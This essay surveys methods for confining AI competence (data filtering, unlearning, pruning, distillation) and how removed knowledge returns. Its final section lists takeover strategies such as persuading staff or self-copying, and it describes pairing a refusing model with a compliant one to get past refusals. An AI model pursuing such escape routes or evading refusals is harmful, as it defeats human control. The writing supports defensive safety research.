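A document filter has to keep or discard each document as a whole, but a little medicine can turn up in an article about almost anything. Suppose 100 articles are 1,000 words long and each contains 50 words about medicine. Removing those 5,000 words means discarding all 100,000. Keeping the articles is risky too, because a model can learn from small amounts of text. OpenAI's GPT-2 learned some basic French in 2019, apparently from occasional French phrases in the English documents it was trained on.

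Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, filtered individual tokens, the words and parts of words that a language model reads, in the training data. They tried to remove medicine and keep biology, rather than remove a dangerous capability, because models small enough for their budget can't do anything dangerous. A classifier marked each token as medical or not. In one version of the method, the model could read the medical tokens but wasn't trained to predict them. In the other, which they call removal, they replaced the medical tokens with a blank marker.

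With medical tokens filtered out of their training data, the largest models did about as well as guessing on two sets of medical exam questions. One of them told a user that bone cysts are a type of bacteria. The models were slightly worse at biology and no worse at other subjects. Filtering out whole documents instead did more harm to the models' knowledge of biology at the same level of medical ignorance.

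Rathi and Radford express the loss as a slowdown. Let C be the computation used to train a filtered model, and C′ the computation with which an unfiltered model reaches the same error on medical text. Then

slowdown = C / C′

In the largest models, with 1.8 billion parameters, document filtering slowed the learning of medicine by a factor of about 30, and token removal slowed it by a factor of over 7,000. An unfiltered model would have learned as much medicine as the model trained with token removal in the first 7,000th of the training.

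The slowdown grows with the size of the model, and a simplified calculation shows why. Suppose that error falls as C^(−b) for an unfiltered model and as C^(−b′) for a filtered one, where b′ is smaller because the filtered model learns medicine more slowly. Setting the two errors equal gives C′ = C^(b′/b), so

slowdown = C^(1 − b′/b)

If b′ is half of b, the slowdown is the square root of C, so a hundred times more computation makes the slowdown ten times larger. This trend is encouraging for developers of big models, but it might not last. Rathi and Radford warn that a sufficiently capable model might learn a subject from the few examples that the filter misses.

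A filtered model already knows English, biology and statistics, so it can learn medicine much faster than an untrained one. A 7,000-fold slowdown therefore doesn't mean that relearning is 7,000 times harder. Rathi and Radford found that larger models needed less retraining, as a proportion of their original training, to catch up, even when the filter had worked well.

Filtering depends on accurate labels. The best classifier disagreed with the reference labels on about 11% of tokens, and adding a few more errors made the filtering much less effective. A developer with a poor classifier can compensate by discarding everything that looks remotely medical, but the model then gets worse at other subjects too.

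Models trained with token removal learned to refuse medical questions about twice as reliably as the unfiltered model did, and still answered ordinary requests. They apparently learned to tell familiar words from unfamiliar ones, which would let them recognise medical questions without knowing any medicine. Models trained with document filtering, by contrast, refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones.

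### Steering knowledge into removable parts

A developer can keep text on an unwanted subject in the training data and have the model learn from it in a part of the network that is easy to delete. In 2024, Alex Cloud and colleagues introduced a method for this called gradient routing. A gradient is the set of adjustments that training makes to the parameters after each example. Gradient routing blocks some of these adjustments, so that examples of the unwanted subject change only the parameters reserved for it. After training, the developer deletes those parameters.

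In one test, Cloud and colleagues trained a small model on children's stories and steered what it learned from forest stories into a separate part of the model. Deleting that part made the model much worse at forest stories and had little effect on its performance on other stories.

*Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) describes an improved version of gradient routing called selective gradient masking. The version Cloud and colleagues used interferes with the signals that pass back through some layers of the network. The newer method directly blocks changes to parameters, and can do this in every layer. As a result, it does less damage to other knowledge, and less of the unwanted knowledge ends up outside the parameters meant to contain it.

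The researchers tested selective gradient masking by removing biology from a model trained on Wikipedia. They compared it with a weak filter, which removed only the articles labelled as biology, and a strict one, which also removed medicine, chemistry and earth science. The weak filter leaves a lot of biology in the articles about medicine, while the strict filter also discards everything in those articles that isn't biology. For the same performance on other subjects, selective gradient masking left the model with less knowledge of biology than either filter did.

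It is also less affected by labelling errors. When a biology article had no label, the model still stored what it learned mostly in the parameters reserved for biology, presumably because it already used those parameters to predict such text. A filter can't correct its own mistakes like this. Retraining the model to recover the lost biology took about seven times as many steps as after a standard unlearning method.

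The models in these experiments were small, and biology has a recognisable vocabulary. Someone building a chemistry specialist would have to steer every other subject into the reserved parameters. If the model's chemistry relied on anything stored there, such as arithmetic or ordinary grammar, deleting those parameters would damage its chemistry too.

### The hacking skills of Kimi K3.1 Pro

When O'Brien and colleagues reviewed the field in 2025, several leading developers said they filtered their training data, but none had published precise details of what they removed or how well the filtering worked. The Chinese company Moonshot AI gave an unusually clear comparison in October 2026, when it announced Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model whose parameters anyone can download and change.

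*Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that Moonshot noticed the model getting steadily better at breaking into software as training continued. The company traced this to security material in the general training data and security tasks among the model's practice problems. It removed both and kept the ordinary programming tasks.

Moonshot then tested the model on recently discovered flaws in real software, such as the Linux kernel. Constantin (2026) gives the results in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*.

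| Model | Hacking tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |

Without the cuts, the new training would have raised the score by 57.2 points. With them, it still rose by 47.7, so about 83% of the improvement came from material that Moonshot had no reason to remove. The cuts look somewhat more effective if we count failures, which doubled from 9.5% to 19%. Differences in skill tend to be harder to see when scores are near 100%, so a harder test might show a wider gap. But the model trained with the cuts still solves about four out of five of these tasks, so it is not incompetent at hacking.

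Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as K3 with much more training on top, so anything K3 had learned about security was still there. The test therefore did not measure the effect of filtering from the beginning. A developer who removed the same material before training K3 might have got a lower score.

K3's training data may have been filtered by accident. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that K3 was strong in general but weak at hacking, and suggests that Moonshot may have trained it largely on answers from Anthropic's Claude, as a US official alleged. Anthropic blocks advanced hacking requests, so those answers would have contained little about advanced hacking. If this is what happened, the gap in K3's abilities lasted only until Moonshot gave it more practice at other things.

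### Facts are easier to filter than skills

Filtering seems to work much better for biology and medicine than for hacking. O'Brien and colleagues think their filter worked because scientific facts are precise and appear in only a small share of documents. Nobody can work out which mutations appeared in a particular experiment from skill at English alone, so a model that never reads about the experiment won't know.

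Breaking into software depends much less on such facts. An attacker has to read unfamiliar code, notice where it does something its author didn't intend, write a program that triggers the fault, and adjust that program until it works. Programmers do nearly all of this when they fix their own bugs. A developer who removed all the training material that teaches these skills would also remove most of the model's programming ability.

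The earlier measure of overlap puts a limit on what filtering can achieve. Even after perfect filtering, the remaining data gives the model a head start in the removed domain, so

relearning effort = (1 − overlap) × N

Suppose an untrained system needs 300 units of effort to learn hacking and 300 to learn weapons biology. If the data left after perfect filtering gives a head start of 0.95 in hacking and 0.3 in weapons biology, relearning takes 15 units for hacking and 210 for weapons biology. These numbers are invented, but the remaining data always limits how much relearning effort a filter can require. Better classifiers can bring a developer closer to that limit but can't raise it.

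The classifiers may also select the wrong text. Rathi and Radford point out that theirs finds text *about* medicine, while the goal is to remove text that makes a model *good at* medicine. These are nearly the same for facts, but the examples that best teach a skill used in security, such as debugging, may never mention security.

Persuasion is probably closer to hacking than to biology in this respect. Advertisements, novels, court reports and replies to hostile reviewers contain examples of it, and filtering by technical terms would miss them. O'Brien and colleagues discuss two studies in which models trained without toxic text were sometimes easier to trick into bad behaviour after safety training. They suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge but fails for behaviour that doesn't require it.

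Filtering works best on facts, but facts are also the easiest kind of competence for a user to restore, as the questions with passages showed. Missing skills take longer to restore because the model has to practise.

### Unlearning

Filtering has to happen before or during training, but a developer may discover a problem only afterwards. Retraining a leading model is so expensive that developers have a strong incentive to repair the finished one instead.

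A standard unlearning method, known as RMU, works on activations, the numbers that pass between the layers of a network as it processes text. Let h(x) be the activations in one layer for a text x on the unwanted subject, and h(y) those for a text y on anything else. Let h₀(y) be the activations for y before unlearning began, and r a fixed list of random numbers. RMU fine-tunes the model to make

|h(x) − r|² + α |h(y) − h₀(y)|²

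as small as possible. The first term replaces the model's processing of the unwanted subject with noise. The second keeps everything else as it was, and α sets the balance between them. A related method, circuit breaking, pushes the activations for unwanted text away from their old direction instead of toward random numbers.

These methods look very good at first. Models with circuit breaking scored even lower than the filtered models on the multiple-choice questions about weapons biology. They did badly even when the prompt contained the answer, which is an advantage over filtering. In Rathi and Radford's experiment, the model treated with RMU was initially much worse at medical text than any filtered model.

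The unlearned model's advantage disappeared once retraining began. Its error fell sharply almost at once, while the filtered models improved gradually. For the largest models, relearning took 13 times as much retraining after token removal as after unlearning. The ratio was 3 when the model could still read the medical tokens, and 1.5 for document filtering.

That last figure is far below the tenfold advantage that O'Brien and colleagues found for document filtering. Both studies found that filtered models take longer to retrain than unlearned ones, but the size of the difference depends on how the experiment is done. These two differed in the subject, the size of the models, the unlearning method and the level that counts as recovery. O'Brien and colleagues chose to discard too much rather than too little, while Rathi and Radford set their filter to balance the two kinds of error.

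### Are the facts really gone?

A model could recover quickly because it learns fast or because it never lost the knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues found evidence for the second explanation when they fine-tuned their models on unrelated text. Circuit breaking soon stopped working, and the models treated with it could again answer questions about weapons biology. The filtered models learned nothing about the subject from the same text, so the circuit-broken models must have had the knowledge all along.

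Aghyad Deeb and Fabien Roger designed a more direct test in 2024. They split the facts that a model was supposed to have unlearned into two groups, chosen so that knowing one group wouldn't help in guessing the other. They then retrained the model on the first group and tested it on the second. It recovered 88% of its original accuracy, whereas it should have kept failing those questions if unlearning had erased the facts.

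Samyak Jain and colleagues had suggested an explanation in 2023, when they found that fine-tuning usually adds a thin "wrapper" around a model's existing abilities and rarely changes the abilities themselves. An unlearned model may therefore still contain the knowledge and have learned only to garble it in its answers. In that case, unlearning resembles the added component discussed earlier under refusals, which makes a model reason badly about a forbidden subject, and relearning takes only the effort needed to disable that component.

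Deeb and Roger also found that the choice of facts can make unlearning look more effective than it is. Researchers sometimes test a method by fine-tuning a model on new facts and then trying to remove them, but these facts may be easier to remove than ones the model learned during its main training.

### Cutting a specialist out of a general model

Pruning means deleting parts of a network, such as individual neurons (the small units that do its calculations). It is closer to what someone building a specialist wants, because they can keep what the chosen task needs and delete the rest. This would be easy if each skill had its own neurons.

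Michaud and colleagues tried removing a skill from networks trained on the kind of artificial puzzle they had used to study learning. The networks learned two separate families of parity puzzles, each with three simple puzzles and one that combined them. The researchers then tried to preserve the networks' ability to solve the first combined puzzle while removing their ability to solve the second. They switched off each neuron in turn, measured how much the error on the first combined puzzle changed, and deleted the neurons that had the least effect.

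Performance on the first combination soon dropped, but a little extra training restored it. That training was too brief to teach the combination to a network that had never learned it, so the deletions must have left much of the original mechanism in place. Unfortunately, a little training could often restore some of the second combination too. The same neurons contributed to both skills, and the degree of entanglement varied a lot between networks that differed only in their random starting values.

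Michaud and colleagues then gave the network a reason to tidy itself up. They continued training it on the first combination alone and added a penalty for every neuron in use. If neuron g has the weights θ₁, θ₂ and so on, the penalty is

R = Σ √(θ₁² + θ₂² + …)

where the sum runs over all neurons g. Suppose that two neurons have two weights each. If the first neuron's weights are 3 and 4 and the second's are both 0, the penalty is √(9 + 16) = 5. If the 3 is in one neuron and the 4 in the other, it is 3 + 4 = 7. The same numbers cost less when they are together, so training tends to empty some neurons completely. Anything that helps only with the second combination adds to the penalty and brings no benefit, so it shrinks away.

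This worked very well on the puzzles. The researchers could delete more neurons without losing the first combination, and they could no longer recover the second, no matter how many neurons they deleted.

They then took a network that recognises handwritten digits and tried to make a smaller one that handles only even digits. They compared pruning with training a small network from scratch and with distillation, in which a new model learns to imitate an existing model's outputs. Pruning needed the fewest examples to reach 97% accuracy, and it was the only method that consistently reached that level with fewer than 25 neurons in the hidden layers.

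Finally, they pruned Llama-3.2-1B, a general language model of about a billion parameters, to specialise it in Python code. Pruning it and briefly retraining it on Python took much less data than building a model of the same size from scratch or by distillation. But deleting neurons at random worked about as well as deleting the ones that seemed least important for Python. The penalty made the model easier to prune but slightly worsened its performance, and simple pruning followed by retraining was still more efficient overall.

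If Python had its own neurons, choosing neurons carefully should have worked much better than choosing them at random. The result suggests that the model spreads its knowledge of Python widely, although the researchers ranked neurons in a simple way and a better method might show a larger difference. The pruned model was smaller and good at Python, but they didn't measure what it could do outside Python, and it may have kept a fair amount of its other abilities. That doesn't matter to someone who only wants a cheap programming assistant, but it is the main question for someone who wants to confine a model's competence to one field.

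### Teaching a fresh model

Efficiency aside, distillation has an advantage over pruning, because a student model that starts with random parameters can learn only what the teacher's outputs reveal. A pruned model keeps some of the general model's parameters, along with whatever knowledge those parameters still contain.

Bruce Lee and colleagues used this in 2025 to make unlearning last. They first trained an ordinary model to imitate one that had never seen the unwanted material. The two models then behaved almost identically, which is about as good as unlearning could be if judged by outputs alone. But a little retraining brought the old competence back, because the imitation had changed the model's behavior while leaving its underlying abilities largely intact.

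They then used an unlearned model as the teacher for a student with random parameters. The student learned the teacher's useful behaviour but not its hidden competence. Retraining the student to have that competence was about as hard as retraining a model that had learned from perfectly filtered data.

Training a new student takes a lot of computation, so Lee and colleagues also tried a version that needs less. They added random noise to the parameters of a copy of the unlearned model, then trained the damaged copy to imitate the undamaged one. More noise erases more of the hidden competence, but the damage takes more training to repair. At its strongest setting, the method was as robust as training a model from scratch on perfectly filtered data, and it used 60 to 80% as much computation.

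In one of their tests, they removed a skill rather than a set of facts, taking multiplication and division out of a small model while keeping addition and subtraction. These skills are closely related, since multiplication is repeated addition, so the success is evidence against the view that only facts can be separated. But arithmetic is much simpler than hacking, and none of the models had more than 500 million parameters. O'Brien and colleagues note that the retraining tests were also short, at no more than 500 steps.

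If a general model's answers about chemistry also show how to plan, explain and argue, a student model that learns to imitate them will learn some of those skills too, so it won't be competent only in chemistry.

### How the methods compare

By 2026, researchers generally regarded filtering as the hardest safeguard to remove from a downloadable model, while unlearning that survives retraining was still a goal for future work. The experiments support ranking filtering above unlearning, but they use different models and different levels of recovery, so the amounts of retraining in the table are only roughly comparable.

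| Method | What it removes | Side effects | Relearning cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering documents | Facts on the subject, plus anything else in the same documents | None visible on short tests of other subjects | From 1.5 to more than 10 times that of unlearning |
| Filtering tokens | Facts on the subject | Slight loss in neighbouring subjects | Up to 13 times that of unlearning |
| Selective gradient masking | Knowledge stored in the reserved parameters | Less damage to other subjects than filtering, for the same removal | About 7 times that of unlearning |
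| Filtering only the later training (Kimi K3.1 Pro) | A small part of the hacking skill | Not reported | Little left to relearn |
| Unlearning | Mostly the use of the knowledge, not the knowledge itself | Small in some tests, serious in others | Very low, often a few hundred training steps or fewer |
| Pruning | Neurons that seem unimportant for the chosen task | Lower performance until the model gets more training | Often low on puzzles; not measured in language models |
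| Pruning with a penalty | The unwanted skill, on puzzles | Slightly worse at Python | High on puzzles; not measured in language models |
| Distilling an unlearned model into a fresh one | Whatever the teacher's outputs no longer show | The expense of training a new model | About as high as for perfect filtering, in small models |

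## Would the limits hold when the system is in use?

Developers apply filtering, unlearning and distillation before a system is in use. A specialist system that passes every test when its training ends could still become competent in other fields later. It might work out the missing facts from what it knows, read them, learn new skills while in use, or get help from another system.

### Working out what was left out

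If developers remove a fact from a model, the model may still be able to deduce it from related facts that remain. *Connecting the Dots* (Treutlein et al., 2024) tested whether language models can do this when the evidence is scattered over thousands of training examples. The researchers gave five famous cities code names, such as "City 50337" for Paris, and fine-tuned GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, on distances and directions between these cities and others at least 2,000 km away. No single example is enough to identify a city. One distance places it somewhere on a circle, a second usually narrows it to two points, and a third determines which of the two is correct.

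After training on 5,045 examples per city, GPT-3.5 named the right city 56% of the time without writing out its reasoning, and GPT-4 did better. But both models' earlier training had already covered Paris in detail, so they only had to attach a new label to it. They were much less reliable when they had to work out a mixture of two unnamed mathematical functions. The researchers thought the models of 2024 were unlikely to piece together dangerous knowledge this way, because that would take far more complicated inference.

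Newer models are better at combining facts without written reasoning. Greenblatt (2026), in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning*, asked questions such as which element has an atomic number equal to the age at which Nikola Tesla died. The model has to recall that Tesla died at 86 and that element 86 is radon, and answer immediately. GPT-4 got 9.7% of two-step questions and 3.9% of three-step questions right. Google's Gemini 3 Pro got 60% and 34% when a string of numbers followed each question, which gave it more computation before it had to answer. On four-step questions, every model scored close to chance.

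Facts that a model learned recently seem harder to combine. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) describes four models that learned invented facts separately. The models could recall each fact perfectly but combined two of them no better than chance. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) reports that the ability to combine facts barely emerges in models with 8 billion parameters trained on a trillion tokens.

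These limits are not very reassuring, because they apply only when the model has to answer immediately. The four models with the invented facts did well when they could write out their reasoning, as most leading models now do. *Improving Latent Generalization Using Test-time Compute* (2026) reports that models trained to reason before answering could use facts from an unfamiliar dataset, but that adding more versions of the training examples didn't help.

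A developer can try to block this by removing the supporting facts too. *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2024) calls a fact deeply unlearned only if it no longer follows from the facts the model retains. In a Harry Potter example from *Making LLMs Truly Forget* (Wang, Niu and colleagues, 2026), a model that has forgotten that Ron and Ginny Weasley are siblings can still deduce it if it knows that they have the same parents.

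Their method looks for the set of facts that breaks every such chain when removed and in which the model has the lowest total confidence. Suppose the model's confidence is 0.9 that Arthur is Ron's father, 0.6 that he is Ginny's father, 0.8 that Molly is Ron's mother and 0.7 that she is Ginny's mother. Removing only the two facts about Ginny breaks both chains, with a total of 1.3 compared with 3.0 for all four facts.

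On Gemma4-31B, a general model from Google, the results for one unlearning method show the trade-off:

| What the researchers removed | How far the supporting chains weakened (1 = completely) | Share of answers about nearby facts that stayed the same |
|---|---|---|
| The target facts only | 0.39 | 93% |
| The target facts and all supporting facts | 1.00 | 20% |
| The target facts and the cheapest cut | 0.58 | 84% |

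With two other unlearning methods, removing all the supporting facts reduced the model's scores for nearby facts and general reasoning to zero. Removing as little as possible also worked less well as the number of targets grew. On another model, the average weakening fell from 0.99 with 50 targets to 0.73 with 200. Leaving a model with only chemistry would involve far more targets.

A model can also learn a skill that its training data leaves out. In chess, a player whose king is under attack is in check and must deal with the threat at once. Marosi and Antal (2026), in *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*, trained small models to predict moves using only games in which no check occurs. They then showed these models the first check in new games. The models' top-ranked legal reply matched the player's actual move in 65–68% of games, compared with 68–71%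 for models trained on ordinary games.

The models were worse at telling which replies were legal. Marosi and Antal tested this with pairs of positions and the same two moves, where the move that was legal in one position was illegal in the other. The largest model trained without any examples of check preferred the legal move in both positions in 78% of pairs, compared with at least 93% for normally trained models. Most of what makes a good reply to check is ordinary good chess, which the models had learned from the remaining games.

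How much a system can infer about subjects left out of its training depends on the data that remain. It could learn almost nothing about how to deceive a laboratory manager from protein sequences, but somewhat more from chemistry papers, because people wrote them to convince other people.

### Reading it

A system that can read can use a missing fact if someone supplies it. Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues (2024), in *UnUnlearning*, illustrate this with a model that has perfectly forgotten tigers. It still understands "big", "striped" and "cat", so a user can define a tiger as a big striped cat, and the model can then reason about tigers. Removing "striped" as well would damage its knowledge of zebras. Shumailov and colleagues conclude that even perfect unlearning needs a filter on what the model reads. The filtered biology models from O'Brien and colleagues support this conclusion, because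 they did well once the prompt contained the missing passage.

Models acquire skills much less well by reading than by training. When Treutlein and colleagues put up to 200 of their distance examples in GPT-3.5's prompt instead of training on them, it essentially failed to identify the cities, and using 200 examples rather than 10 made little difference. However, they didn't let it write out its reasoning, and GPT-4 did better in early trials. *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (2026) covers stronger models that could reason at length. These models read a random walk through a hidden structure, such as a line of connected points, and then had to use that structure in another task. Even the leading models only partly succeeded, and they did best on simple lines.

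A chemistry system that reads a book on negotiation will probably know a lot about negotiation and still negotiate badly. The limit is weaker for skills close to the ones the system already has. For instance, the model trained on pre-1931 text made small changes to Python programs after reading a few examples.

Tools are more dangerous than books in this respect, because a tool can do the skilled work itself. A system that can't find flaws in software may still be able to download a program that finds them and follow its instructions.

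The obvious way to prevent this is to restrict the system's inputs. AlphaFold takes in only biological sequences and related data, so nobody can explain negotiation to it. An AI research assistant needs a wider range of inputs. *Bounded AI might be viable*, an essay Mateusz wrote at the research group Convergence Analysis, describes an AI that searches for drug candidates and tests them on cells or miniature organs. It has to understand the literature, browse the internet, design experiments and correct faults while they run. But it must not be good at modelling human psychology, or at the computer engineering it would need to copy itself elsewhere.

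An assistant with free access to the internet could quickly read about both forbidden subjects. A more cautious developer could give it only a fixed library of chemistry papers and readings from the instruments, and have a person answer its other questions. This would slow the work down, and the person would have to judge which answers are safe. Shumailov and colleagues point out that it is hard to tell what a model can infer by combining a harmless fact with everything else it knows.

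### Learning on the job

A frozen model, whose parameters no longer change, can learn facts by reading but has trouble learning new skills. If large research projects keep demanding new skills, as Gillen and Barnett argue, learning facts won't be enough to complete them.

Marosi and Antal's experiments suggest that a capable model can pick up a missing skill very quickly. They taught chess models that had never trained on replies to check how to answer checks. At its most advanced stage, each model needed less than 1% of the data that a new model would need, or 3–7.5% including a warm-up period without any replies to check. A language model with 7 billion parameters, trained without the capitals of countries, needed 1–2% to learn them. On the earlier measure, these skills had an overlap of more than 0.9 with the rest of the training.

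The trained chess models' head start came mostly from knowing chess, rather than from being quick to learn anything. Marosi and Antal tested this by also teaching them a scrambled rule, which was as hard as the real one for a new model but made no sense as chess. The trained models needed 2.4 to 16 times as much data to learn the scrambled rule as the real one.

The missing skill also became cheaper to learn as the models improved at everything else. Let q be the target level in the missing skill, and p the level that a normally trained model of the same size has reached at the same stage of progress. Once p is above q, the cost in chess, as a share of the data a new model would need, is roughly

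cost = 0.30 × 10^(−1.12 s), where s = ln(p/(1 − p)) − ln(q/(1 − q))

If the target is 60% and the normal model is at 80%, s is 0.98 and the cost is about 2.4%. If the normal model improves to 90%, the cost falls to about 0.3%. A specialist could therefore become less confined as it gets better at its science, even if its scores outside the science stay the same.

Whether that happens depends on how the new skill relates to the old ones. Answering checks is part of chess, and capitals turn up throughout ordinary text, so we would expect a large head start in both cases. A chemistry system may have no more of a head start on persuasion than the chess models had on the scrambled rule, but nobody has run this experiment on a system trained only on chemistry.

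There is also some evidence that new learning can stay narrow. In chess, knights jump over other pieces, so a player can't block a knight's check and has to capture the knight or move the king. Marosi and Antal trained a very small model on 3,072 replies to knight checks. On new knight checks, the probability it gave to legal moves rose from 57% to 90%. In positions where the only legal reply was to block, that probability fell from 39% to 35%. The model had learned to answer one kind of check but not another, although the same rule covers both. This was a single training run, but the result is encouraging for anyone who wants to confine an AI to one science.

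Fine-tuning can also change how a model behaves far outside the subject of the training. OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-4o on incorrect advice about car maintenance, and the model began to suggest robbing a bank. GPT-4o already knew what bank robbery was, so this was a change in conduct rather than competence. But it means developers can't assume that training on one subject affects only that subject.

Developers can prevent this kind of change by freezing the parameters. As a compromise, they can let only a small part of the network change, but Marosi and Antal found that this is a weak barrier. When only one layer or a small add-on could change, most of the chess models still learned to answer checks, using 1.3 to 7.4 times as much data as when everything could change, which is far less than a new model needs. It may be better to control what the system learns from. Measurements of yields and melting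 points teach less about people than a year of emails with suppliers does. A developer could also restore the original parameters after each project so that stray skills don't accumulate, but the system would lose useful skills too.

### Working with other systems

Even a system that never changes can become part of something more capable. Suppose a task has two parts. System A succeeds at the first part 90% of the time and at the second 3% of the time, while system B's success rates are reversed. Either system alone completes the whole task in 2.7% of attempts (0.9 × 0.03). If each does the part it is good at, they complete it in 81% (0.9 × 0.9).

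Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024), in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, found a jump of this size in practice. They combined a strong model that refused harmful requests with a weaker one that usually complied but lacked the skill. The strong model did the difficult, innocent-looking part of the work and the weaker one did the rest. On one type of programming task, the pair succeeded 43% of the time, while neither model alone exceeded about 3%. Replacing either model with a better one generally raised the success rate.

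Another AI graded these results, and the tasks were artificial, but the gap is too large for grading errors to explain easily. The experiment is less direct evidence about specialists, because the strong model could do the whole task but refused, whereas a confined specialist would be unable to do it. Still, systems that fail alone can succeed together, whatever the reason for each one's failures, and Jones and colleagues conclude that testing models one at a time isn't enough.

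This is another reason to count everything the model works with as part of the system. Mateusz points out that this larger system can do more than the model alone if it includes a program that lets the model act repeatedly, or less if it includes a monitor that stops certain actions.

By that standard, almost no useful specialist AI is confined, because its users are general intelligences. A chemist with AlphaFold can do chemistry and also talk a manager into giving up a password. For control, it matters which part directs the others. AlphaFold gains no influence over anything else when a chemist or a general AI model sends it a sequence. But a research agent that can ask a general chatbot for a persuasive email and then send it has gained the skill at persuasion that its developers left out.

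Developers can block the second arrangement by giving the agent no way to contact other models and having people pass on its requests. They can't do much about the first, because if anyone can download a chemistry specialist, anyone can connect it to a general model that can use it.

### Conditions for lasting confinement

A specialist will stay confined if it meets five conditions:

- Closed inputs: nothing from outside the domain reaches it.
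- Frozen weights: its parameters don't change while it is in use.
- High relearning cost: teaching it another domain takes nearly as much data and computation as starting from scratch.
- No general partner: it can't call on a system or person that will do whatever it asks.
- Repeated testing: someone keeps checking its competence outside the domain, including after every change.

The conditions partly compensate for one another. For example, the difficulty of relearning matters less if nobody can change the weights than if anyone can download them.

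| Condition | AlphaFold-like predictor | Autonomous researcher |
|---|---|---|
| Closed inputs | Yes, by design | Partly, with a fixed library and people to answer questions |
| Frozen weights | Yes, unless someone fine-tunes a copy | Possible during a project, but it would learn fewer new skills |
| High relearning cost | Probably for persuasion or hacking; not for nearby biology | Unlikely if it starts from a general model; unknown if it doesn't |
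| No general partner | It can't contact one, but one can use it | Possible if people handle all its contact with the outside |
| Repeated testing | Easy, because it can't even take most of the tests | Necessary after every update, and expensive |

Predictors like AlphaFold meet nearly all the conditions, though no one tried to confine them. They still need some care within biology. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) describes a protein model trained without data on viruses. The study measured how well the model's predictions ranked laboratory results, on a scale where 1 is perfect. On viral proteins, the model scored 0.116 lower than one trained on unfiltered data. Fine-tuning on a mixture that included viral data reduced the gap to 0.063, and further training on the withheld data before fine-tuning removed it, so the limit lasts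 only as long as the missing data are hard to get.

An autonomous researcher could meet the conditions on inputs, weights and partners only by giving up some of its autonomy. The difficulty of relearning missing skills is the one condition that developers might improve without making the system less useful. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) tested this with medicine, by training a model on filtered text and, at intervals, adjusting its parameters to make its predictions of medical text worse. A billion-parameter model trained this way needed more than 20 times as much medical fine-tuning data to catch up with an unfiltered model as one trained with filtering alone. It isn't known whether this works for large models, or for skills such as persuasion that have no clear boundary.

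### Testing for absence

A single success proves that a system can do something, but a failure shows only that it didn't do it that time. Suppose a system fails n independent attempts at a task. The highest success rate p that is still plausible, at the usual 95% level, satisfies

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

After 300 failed attempts, the true success rate could still be 1%. At that rate, someone who makes 1,000 attempts is almost certain to succeed at least once.

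Even those 300 failures are evidence only about the type of question the testers asked. In *Leak-Resistant Unlearning*, Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2026) give the example of a model that no longer states Tom Cruise's nationality but can still name the continent his country is on. They tested six unlearning methods on three models, using direct questions and several kinds of indirect ones. In one case, the model's accuracy fell by 80% on direct questions but did not fall at all on questions that required reasoning backwards from a false statement. In other cases, the indirect questions made the unlearning look more thorough than the direct ones did, so no single type of question is always the strictest.

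Researchers could also bring some of the knowledge back without teaching the model anything, sometimes just by repeating the key words of a question. Rounding the parameters to fewer digits, which people often do to run a model on cheaper hardware, can also undo the small changes that unlearning makes.

A model can also score low because it is unfamiliar with the test's format. O'Brien and colleagues checked for this by giving their filtered models extra practice with multiple-choice questions, after removing any biology research from them. The practice made little difference to the models' scores, which supports their view that the models lacked the knowledge.

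But even if a model is really ignorant of something, that is weak evidence of how long it will stay ignorant. Marosi and Antal compared models that all scored close to the minimum in a missing skill, and tried to predict which of each pair would need less data to learn it. Predictions based on the models' current scores were right 53% of the time, close to chance, while those based on the progress of a normally trained model at the same stage were right 85% of the time.

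A careful tester would therefore directly measure how much effort the system needs to relearn a forbidden skill. The tester has to use a copy, because a system that relearns the skill during the test will still have it afterward. AlphaFold would need only one round of these tests per version. An AI researcher that learns from its work every week would need them every week, in every domain of concern.

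## Would a specialised system be safer?

Weekly relearning tests would be expensive, and they are worth the money only if a system confined to one science is safer than a general one. The main reason to think it is safer is that an AI would need several skills to escape human control. If it lacks enough of them, it can't escape, whatever it is trying to achieve.

### The argument from missing competences

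Stated exactly, the argument has four premises:

1. To take control away from people, an AI has to carry out some strategy.
2. Every workable strategy requires several competences, such as long-term planning, influencing people, breaking into computers, and acquiring money or equipment.
3. For each of these strategies, the system lacks at least one competence that the strategy requires.
4. The system can't learn that competence or borrow it from anyone else.

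If all four are true, the system can't take control. The argument's great attraction is that none of the four depends on the system's goals. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) points out that nobody knows how to give an AI agent goals that reliably prevent unwanted behaviour. Developers may describe the goal badly, or the AI may learn a goal that looks right in training but turns out to be different in use. Neither mistake leads to a takeover if the system isn't capable of one.

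Low scores in a few fields aren't enough, because the gaps have to block every strategy. Here are three simplified examples:

| Strategy | Competences it requires |
|---|---|
| Talk an employee into releasing the system | Planning, influencing people |
| Copy itself to computers elsewhere | Planning, breaking into computers |
| Hire people to build something it has designed | Planning, influencing people, acquiring money |

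A system with no skill at influencing people could still copy itself elsewhere. To block all three strategies, developers have to leave out either planning or both influence and computer intrusion. A system can't do open-ended research without planning its experiments, so the developers of an AI scientist have to leave out at least the other two. They also have to think of every strategy that a very capable system might find.

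The argument applies when an AI takes control, but not when people give it control. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), the engineer K. Eric Drexler warns of AI services that please the people they harm. If a government follows a pesticide system's advice for years without checking it, the system has great influence over farming without having persuaded anyone.

A takeover also may not require competence in several fields. The philosopher Nick Bostrom suggested in 2014 that a system could gain a decisive advantage, which he called a "superpower", by excelling in just one field, such as hacking, technology or social manipulation. Drexler points out that a system has a superpower only if it is far better in that field than the rest of civilisation combined. A hacking system that would be unstoppable today might achieve little once defenders have equally good AI. The safe level of competence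 therefore depends on what everyone else can do, so a developer can't set a permanent threshold.

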